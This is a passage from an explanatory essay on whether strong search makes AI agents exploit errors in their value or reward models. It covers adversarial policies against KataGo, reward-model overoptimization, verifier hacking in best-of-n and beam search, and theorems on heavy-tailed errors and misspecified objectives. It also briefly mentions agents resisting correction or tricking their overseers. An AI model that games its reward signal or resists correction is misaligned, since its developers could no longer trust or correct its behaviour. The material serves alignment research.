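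Go programs' learned evaluations contain errors. KataGo, the strongest freely available program when the studies began, combines a tree search with a network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and looked for one or two stones they could add that should not affect the result but greatly changed KataGo's estimate of its winning chances. They found such additions in all 19 test games when KataGo did not search, in 89% when it simulated 25 continuations per move, and in 58% when it simulated 50.

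In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo using only legal moves. The training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent's main strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The opponent is poor at ordinary Go, and human amateurs can beat it.

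More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only gradually. The opponent won every game against a slightly modified KataGo with no search, and 97% of games against KataGo with about 4,000 simulated continuations per move, which is already a superhuman level. It won 82% at a million continuations and 72% at ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million continuations can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

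*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo: practice on positions that show the trick, nine rounds of training against new attackers, and a replacement program with a different type of neural network. Each defence worked against some attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. More search again lowered the attackers' win rates, but by very different amounts. One new opponent beat the program that had been through nine rounds of training in 81% of games at 512 continuations, but in only 4% at 4,096. At 65,536 continuations, the last attacker from that training still won 42% of games, while other attackers won 56% against the version that had practised the trick and 78% against the new type of network.

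An outside opponent found errors in these programs' value estimates that KataGo's own search had not found during self-play training equivalent to more than 15,000 days on a single powerful graphics processor. This fits Turner's view that an agent finds tricks mainly when something rewards it for finding them. But KataGo trained against itself, and a copy with the same errors would not have been able to exploit the ring. KataGo's search also did not steer it away from the ring when an opponent offered one, just as the diamond agent accepts a liemond that it comes across.

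More search reduces the harm in Go because it can reach the actual capture, which replaces the network's estimate with a fact. An agent searching for diamonds never reaches such a fact, because however far ahead it looks, it sees more liemonds and its value model scores them the same way.

### Planning without a planner

Many AI systems have no separate planner, so the argument applies to them only if they search in some other way. Some of them carry the results of searches done during training, so they can inherit errors without searching for new ones when they act. Bagatella and Martius point out that a network trained to choose actions with high estimated value optimizes the same thing as a planner that looks one step ahead, and false peaks can trap both. KataGo's policy network, trained on the results of its tree search, plays about as well as top professionals without search, but it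 also loses to the ring every time.

Other networks seem to plan internally. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from rewards, with no built-in world model or planner. They could read the network's planned route and the directions in which it would push the boxes from its internal activity, and they could change the route by altering that activity. The agent also did better when given extra computing steps before moving, as one would expect if it used them to improve a plan.

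Language models also plan ahead to some extent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began a second line, its internal activity represented possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit".

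Choosing between two rhymes is much closer to Turner's picture of comparing a few sensible ideas than to what the planner on Wall did. That planner had scored 3,300 action sequences by the time its plans began to get worse. The Sokoban network may be doing something more like a search, but the experiment didn't test whether extra computing steps also led it to exploit errors in its own evaluations. Developers can also add search from outside a language model, by sampling many of its answers and keeping the one that a verifier or reward model scores highest.

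## Comparison with the overoptimization of reward models

In best-of-n sampling, a developer samples n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, which often comes from a reward model trained on human or AI judgements. This is a very simple planner, and an experimenter can increase its search pressure by raising n. Researchers have therefore been able to measure quite precisely how it goes wrong, and they have made similar measurements for reinforcement learning against reward models. In both cases the scorer is separate from the system it evaluates.

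### A large model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, asked how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as developers optimize it harder against a reward model. Measuring true quality with human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. Whatever this "gold" model preferred counted as right. The experiment had four steps:

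1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the gold model's choices from up to 90,000 of these pairs.
3. Gao and colleagues optimized a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
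4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

At first the proxy's score and the gold score rose together. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which researchers call overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the answers the optimized system gives with those the original language model would have given. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

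KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is the natural one, and the unit is called a nat. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

A gold score of 0 is the original language model's average, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves early on, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. Both can change with the proxy's size and the amount of its training data.

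Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for a certain proxy under best-of-n.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. Here the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 answers. After that the gold score falls slowly, because d barely grows when n is already large. The best of a million answers is worse than the best of 100 but still better than the best of ten. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would be twice as high and would come at around 200 billion answers.

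Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the very start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for instance, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of about 20.

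Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement and damage. Best-of-n picks from the original model's outputs, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

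Their curves average over individual results such as those for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers from the language model, the one that a small proxy scored highest was a sponge, which the gold model rated 0.48. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which the proxy rated 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is also learned, and some of its ratings are odd. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

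### What makes the gold score fall

Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with their size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, and only β improved. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass.

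Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is limited evidence against the premise that more capable agents exploit their value models more, since it comes from only two sizes of a model that could not work out a deliberate strategy against its scorer. Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down for systems that can.

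They also worked out what would happen if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise. If both averages are 0, an answer with proxy score s has an expected gold score of

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

This is the rule behind the earlier bell-curve example, in which half of the winning plan's score was error. Under this rule, the gold score can lag behind the proxy's score but always rises with it. The measured gold scores fell, so the errors must have been of another kind. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy learned from, and they attribute β mostly to this effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation matches the condition under which the optimizer's curse could make a longer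 search harmful, that the largest errors fall on bad options. But the curves alone aren't enough to rule out other explanations, such as errors that are independent of quality but occasionally enormous.

Not every scoring error misleads an optimizer. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 synthesis of research on noisy verifiers, considers a scorer that gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, and its mistakes depend on nothing else about the answer. Wrong answers then average 0.1 and right ones 0.8. The gap between these averages is 30% smaller than a perfect scorer's, but reinforcement learning still favours right answers. Errors become misleading when some recognisable kind of wrong answer is especially likely to pass, because the optimizer can then produce more of that kind.

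### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The optimizer learns about them only from M comparisons and may move at most K nats from the original distribution. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

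σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to it. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the optimizer can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of many draws from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Increasing the search budget K beyond about log(pM) therefore brings no further improvement.

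Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with newer models. A gold model of 70 billion parameters labelled M comparisons, up to 300,000, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n achieved at any n. This peak closely followed the predicted square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%, so the peak rises very slowly as data is added.

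In their proof, too much search is useless but not harmful, because the proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the data, and maximizing such a proxy can't lower the expected true reward. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of discounting for the optimizer's curse. The result suggests that the falling curves come from proxies that are too confident about unfamiliar answers, not from limited data alone. An agent whose value model discounted unfamiliar plans correctly would waste effort by searching too long, but would not end up worse off on average. Yudkowsky raised the difficulty of getting that discount right.

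### Retraining the scorer and combining several

Developers can collect new judgements on the optimized model's answers, train a new reward model on them and optimize again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, and going from three to four would add 0.29βd.

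Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a larger reward model to give the gold score. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive, and the proxy's score tracked it much more closely. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every method left a small amount of overoptimization. The best results came from training each reward model on all the data so far and restarting the language model from its original weights each round.

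When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's weights, the language model did not recover after overoptimizing again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The liemond debate included a similar argument, that training could correct a value network and leave the agent's habit of exploiting it intact. In this experiment, a better scorer was not enough to repair the model that had exploited the old one. But Wolf and colleagues point to a simpler cause, that long optimization had left the model's answers with too little variety.

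Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores developers combine, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presents ensembles as an alternative to larger reward models, which are more robust but not always feasible. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimizing against one reward model often failed to raise the score given by another trained on the same data, so some errors belong to individual models. Ensembles outperformed single models, and they worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, not only in their final training. But they did not eliminate the problem, because all the members shared some errors. For example, five value models that had seen only real diamonds might all score a liemond as a diamond.

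Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, although combinations improved considerably when the reward models were larger. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning does not necessarily make reward models that judge by generating text more robust to overoptimization.

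### Searching against a verifier

The experiments closest to planning keep the language model's weights fixed and search when it answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a language model on school maths problems and had it write 100 solutions to each one. They then trained a second network, the verifier, to predict which solutions reached the right final answer. On new problems, the system sampled many solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. This improved performance about as much as making the language model thirty times larger.

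With a verifier of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose until the system was ranking about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search was more likely to find adversarial solutions that fool the verifier, but they did not test this explanation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall on the same set of problems, and reports a selection rule that prevents the fall. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. If it predicts them badly for a new answer, that answer is probably unfamiliar, so the rule lowers the answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

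A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution rather than only the whole, so it can guide a search through partial solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, first trained one on a public collection of human judgements about solutions that GPT-4 had written. Even best-of-n exploited it easily when their own model, a version of PaLM 2, wrote the solutions. They suspected this happened because PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's. For the next version, they estimated the value of each step by sampling continuations from it, so this version's scores are value estimates in the ordinary sense. With this verifier, search helped on most questions, though not much on the hardest.

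Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested what happens as such a search grows. They used beam search, which extends several partial solutions by one step, scores the results, keeps the best few and repeats. One kind of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other was a process reward model. They compared guided search with sampling complete solutions without a verifier, and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right. The table gives guided search's lead over plain sampling, in percentage points, for one of their language models.

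| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with training only on levels 1 to 4 | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Yu and colleagues found that 77% to 89% of failures in value-guided search occurred because the verifier discarded every partial solution that could have succeeded. In the rest, the language model never produced one.

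The table exaggerates the harm from search, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, which is only useful if somebody else can recognise the right one. Plain sampling benefits most from this, since its attempts are independent. Guided search with 32 solutions still solved more problems than guided search with one. A closer test of search pressure kept eight partial solutions at each step and varied the number of candidates they were chosen from. Increasing that number did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

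Some of the loss comes from the search method. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adjusting how often the search consulted the verifier improved accuracy by up to 3.1% over ordinary beam search, with about half the computation. But better scheduling doesn't remove the verifier's errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that most such search algorithms, including Monte Carlo tree search, assume the score is exact. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n suffers from overoptimization when n is large, and reports that ensembles and other remedies have had varying success.

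### The reward model beside the agent's own value model

An agent that plans with its own value model differs from these systems in several ways.

| | Reward-model experiments | Agent with its own value model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the scorer | Developers, in a separate network | The agent |
| Whether the scorer changes | Fixed, or retrained on labels from the gold model | May change with experience, perhaps with no one to correct it |
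| Whether the optimizer can reflect | No | Possibly |
| What counts as the true score | The gold model, or the right answer | What the designers want, or what the agent would endorse |
| What limits the search | The number of samples, or the distance from the original model | The agent's proposals, its time and its own caution |

The separation between the two networks matters least. Cobbe's verifier gives a score after every token, which Cobbe and colleagues compare to a value function. They used a separate network to prevent overfitting and saw no reason in principle why one network couldn't do both jobs. A search that uses only the score will exploit errors in it, whichever network produces it. In the maths experiment, the model proposing solutions had no reward for fooling the verifier and no information about it, yet accuracy still fell when the search went on too long. This shows that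 a search can find errors even when nothing rewards finding them, and the finding carries over to planners. Accuracy was still rising at 100 solutions, which fits Turner's view that considering a few sensible plans is fairly safe.

Updating the scorer helps in a planner for the same reason it helps in iterated training, but only if something reveals the scorer's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, rediscovered people's standard corner sequences over 40 days and then dropped some in favour of its own. Every game ended in a win or a loss, so real results could correct its evaluations. Wolf's reward models had the gold model to correct them. A deployed agent making liemonds has neither real results nor a gold model to correct its scorer. Even where people keep correcting a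 scorer, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the system may exploit it faster than they can respond, or learn to trick them.

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer even if the score is absurdly high, so these experiments don't test Turner's claim that a reflective agent would avoid such answers. The penalty on unfamiliar answers works like a mechanical version of that caution, and its results show that avoiding doubtful inputs can preserve the benefits of a longer search, at least where unfamiliarity is a good sign of error. On Wall, however, distance from the training data didn't identify the bad plans. FAR AI considers a system that answers hard questions by putting simpler ones to copies of itself. Such a system has an incentive to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, but knowing its own weaknesses also makes it better able to exploit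 them, and one bad answer could spread to the rest.

The experiments do match the liemond case in how the scorer failed. Every label that Gao's proxies learned from was correct by the gold model's standard, and the errors came from how the proxies generalized. But the experiments have no counterpart to mistakes that the agent would itself disown on reflection, because the language model has no standard of its own. They also have no counterpart to an agent that would defend its mistaken values against correction, since the developers could replace a proxy whenever they liked.

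A scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will hold up under search. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, distinguishes between using a score to rank existing behaviour and using it as a training reward or as a gate that decides which actions may run. When a system searches for inputs that pass, one rare region of wrong scores can make the verifier useless. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a verifier's selection errors on a set of test cases predicted whether training against it would go wrong, while its reward accuracy did not. Models exploited verifiers that erred towards high scores, while verifiers that erred towards low scores only weakened the training signal. The experiments trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the constants fitted on one family of tasks did not carry over to others. However, offline reinforcement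 learning also relies on pessimism, which for a planner would mean that the value model should underrate whatever it is uncertain about.

Limits on search are harder to transfer. In Gao's experiments, a penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. It kept the language model from moving too far from its starting point but didn't raise the gold score it could reach at a given distance. Counting plans can also understate how far an agent has gone. Turner's sketch of a planner scores at most 51 plans in ten rounds, far fewer than Cobbe's 400, but each round starts from the previous round's best plan, as in reinforcement learning. If an agent took the best of five random changes in each of ten rounds, its final plan could be up to about 8 nats away from the result of ten unselected changes, a distance that best-of-n needs about 9,000 samples to reach.

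We therefore can't use the fitted values of α and β to predict when a planning agent would start to do worse. They are specific to particular proxies. Also, unlike many planners, best-of-n on a language model only chooses among answers that the original model might have given, so the worst it can do is select a bad one, such as the tornado. A planner that builds each plan on the last can reach plans that it would almost never have proposed at the start.

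## How much a small error in the values costs under strong search

A longer search helps the designers when the value model's errors follow a bell curve. Errors with the same average and spread but a different shape can leave a strong planner with almost nothing of value, and several theorems describe cases in which it ends up with something much worse.

### Rare, enormous errors

Suppose again that the plans' true values follow a standard bell curve. The value model's errors still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but their probability density is now proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². These errors are typically smaller than bell-curve errors. But the model overrates about one plan in 5,000 by more than 10, which practically never happens with bell-curve errors.

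| Plans compared | Winner's true value, bell-curve error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With the new errors, the true value of the highest-scoring plan peaks at about 1.3 when the planner compares around 40 plans, then falls towards 0, the average for all plans, as it compares more. When it compares a million plans, the highest-scoring one has an average score of about 81 but an average true value of only 0.06.

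In this example, an error above 80 is about as common as a true value above 5. A plan is therefore much more likely to score 80 because of one huge error than because it is exceptionally good, so a search for very high scores finds ordinary plans with huge errors. If the errors followed a bell curve, a high-scoring plan would most likely be fairly good and somewhat overrated by the model.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about plans that score above a threshold, assuming the error in the score is independent of true value. The first concerns heavy-tailed errors, where the chance that the error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of true value, and a mild regularity condition holds, the average true value of these plans falls back to the overall average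 as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead thins faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these plans grows without limit as the threshold rises.

The first result, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic", means only that the search achieves nothing. An average plan for the diamond agent probably produces no diamonds and does no harm. A disaster requires either that the large errors fall on bad plans, as in Yudkowsky's example with the ten options, or that the average plan is itself dangerous.

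### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, hoping that the reward model's errors are small for answers close to the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

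Suppose the heavy-tailed errors above apply to a language model's answers. If the model gives its usual answers 99% of the time and answers with an error above 1,000 the other 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 15. The KL divergence is 0.17 nats, compared with 3.62 nats for best-of-100. If it instead gives an answer with an error above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the gain is the same but the divergence is 0.0003 nats. True quality hardly changes in either case. The divergence is so small because it depends on how often the model gives the high-error answers, multiplied by the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. In the first case they are about 47 million times more likely, a number whose natural logarithm is about 18.

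The theorem shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together, in which case true quality might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, because once the reward is large, the model can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. Capping the reward would prevent the problem, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about very large gains and losses.

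Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have such tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The responses' scores looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with light tails. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring sequences. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. But the sequence was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would incur about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

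This is evidence against the heavy-tailed explanation of overoptimization for small reward models from 2024, but it doesn't rule it out, since the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also doesn't show that light tails are enough for safety. Gao and colleagues measured falling gold scores, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in such experiments depend on quality. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard bell curve, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for plans whose true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The errors have light tails and average 0 at every level of quality. But the highest scores come from overrated middling plans, so the winner's expected true value ends up no higher than 1, however strongly the planner selects.

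### Values that leave something out

A value model might be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with several attributes, all of which people want more of. A constraint limits the total, so an agent can't raise every attribute indefinitely. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

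One example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the value of a state is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total value of 16. The designers tell it to maximize revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As it shifts resources towards them, it reaches the best possible total, 20, when all four attributes are 5. But it keeps shifting resources, and if no attribute can fall below 0, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the others at 0, for a total of 14.1.

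The loss in this illustration is modest because the neglected attributes can't fall far. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell says when the outcome gets worse than any level one cares to name:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in each attribute, with further conditions on how they combine, are enough for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
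- The robot continues until its proxy gets as high as it can, or grows without limit.

Under these conditions, the result holds for any starting state and any method of optimization. The second condition seems realistic for attributes such as health or safety. The assumption of competition for resources is more doubtful at small scales. An agent could dig one diamond mine without reducing most of what people value, but not if it turned the whole economy to producing diamonds.

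Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy tracks people's real values exactly, although nobody knows how to list all those attributes. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the world step by step if the robot wastes no resources, moves slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't interfere with the corrections.

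### Value functions that are wrong in one place

A learned value model will seldom ignore an important attribute entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore also consider an agent that values everything people value but weighs the attributes differently. They show that if the set of achievable states is bounded, then for any state where improving one attribute would worsen another, some value function that increases with every attribute ranks that state highest, or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. An agent with that value function will choose the state even if people rate it very low.

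In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as possible, leaving customers with no satisfaction. Because it still cares about both, it won't serve fewer meals without a gain in satisfaction. It can reach the worst possible state only if the set of achievable states is unusual.

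Another of their models has a finite number of states, each of which people rate from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the agent's ratings differ from theirs in at most a share β of the states. Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as any process that concentrates on the states the agent rates highest as its power grows. They call an agent's values catastrophic if every such optimizer, in the limit of its power, produces the worst expected result by human standards. If people rate no state a perfect 1, an agent can have catastrophic values once β is large enough for it to misrate a single state.

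They illustrate this with a railway agent that controls two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9 to people, turning only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both causes a crash worth 0. The agent's ratings match the first three values, but it rates the crash at 1.0. Suppose it chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(k × its rating), where k is its optimizing power. At k = 0 it picks at random, and the average value to people is 0.5. At k = 10 the average is about 0.26, and at k = 50 it is below 0.01.

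Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, in which an agent's ratings may differ from people's by more than a small tolerance, but only on a small share of states. Some catastrophic value function meets both limits, however strict they are. They build one by adding a thin spike at the state people like least. The result assumes that the states used to test the agent are spread over the whole world, so the spike can be narrow enough to fall between them.

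These theorems show only that catastrophic values can pass a given test. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spike as not particularly natural. To estimate how often training would produce such a spike, they would need a probability distribution over the value functions that training tends to produce, which they don't have. The theorems also describe the limit of infinite optimizing power, from a starting distribution that gives every state some chance. A planner that samples a million plans at random has about a one in a thousand chance of hitting a spike that covers one plan in a billion. A planner that climbs towards high scores could find the spike much sooner if it has wide slopes, and so could a planner that understands how its own scoring works.

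Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "small error". If a value model is never wrong by more than ε on any plan, the plan it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however long the search, because the model can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. But a model that is almost always right can be completely wrong about one plan, and a strong enough search may select that plan. Testing on a sample of ordinary plans measures only average accuracy. Adversarial inputs for image classifiers suggest that learned models usually lack an error bound that holds for every input.

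### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers could try to teach the agent enough about their preferences to exclude such failures. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information this takes. The agent in the paper receives a fixed objective, learns how its environment works and then maximizes the objective. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

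They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that lies between two baselines. One is the result of optimizing an arbitrary objective with full knowledge of the environment. The other is the best result of acting with no information about either the environment or the designers' wishes. An untrained robot mostly falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something in which people can't live. Their theorem says that an objective that avoids catastrophe must carry at least this many bits of information about the designers' true preferences:

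bits ≥ (1/a) × D(T, b)

Here T is the safety threshold and b is roughly the true reward from optimizing an arbitrary objective. D(T, b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities T and b. The quantity a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. The factor 1/a appears because the designers can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to describe many acceptable ones in case the first few are out of reach.

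The limit depends heavily on these quantities. If T is 0.5, b is 0.001 and a is one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, far less data than developers use to train language models. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. They offer these figures as an interpretation of the formula and haven't measured them.

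The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people like one world in which everyone is healthy gives no information about how they would rate a nearly identical world. Learned concepts are useful because they generalize in such cases. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form groups, with the same reward throughout a group and independent rewards between groups. They argue that the limit could stay large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This argument seems less convincing for broad groups. A capable agent could almost certainly bring about some outcome in which its customers' software works, and if all such outcomes form one group, a is close to 1 and the factor 1/a has little effect.

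The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes after the agent starts learning about its environment. Marklund and colleagues think continually learning people's preferences is a promising way around the limit. They add that many current systems stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly optimize an objective when they act, but they don't determine when such systems are safe.

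### Pink diamonds and human faces

Turner argued that slightly different values need not lead to disaster. He imagined two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. He expected both to make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He expected a grader-optimizer to make none, even though its goal may look more like the white-diamond lover's than the pink-diamond lover's does.

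The comparison is a good example of an error that is small everywhere. If the white-diamond lover thinks a pink stone is worth 90% as much as a white one, and both take the same resources to make, she still gets 90% of what she wanted when the other person takes over. But both people already have a correct concept of diamond, and they differ only over colour, which neither would sacrifice diamonds for. Someone who counted liemonds as a third colour of diamond would differ from them just as slightly in every ordinary situation, but would fill the world with liemonds. So Turner's case shows that some differences in values are harmless, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce differences of that kind.

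*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists what Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, sees as gaps in the standard argument for existential risk from superhuman AI. In it, she compares human values to human faces. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image look like a face, yet image generators learned it from examples well enough to produce convincing new faces. On this view, a system might learn human values from examples with similarly small, harmless errors.

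In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her point by point and argued that AI values could differ from human values by more than people commonly acknowledge. Another reply was that a generator draws a typical face, whereas an agent looks for the state with the most of some quality. Similarly, someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most likely one. Even if everything the generator draws looks normal, the image that a learned model rates as the most face-like of all possible images may look nothing like a face.

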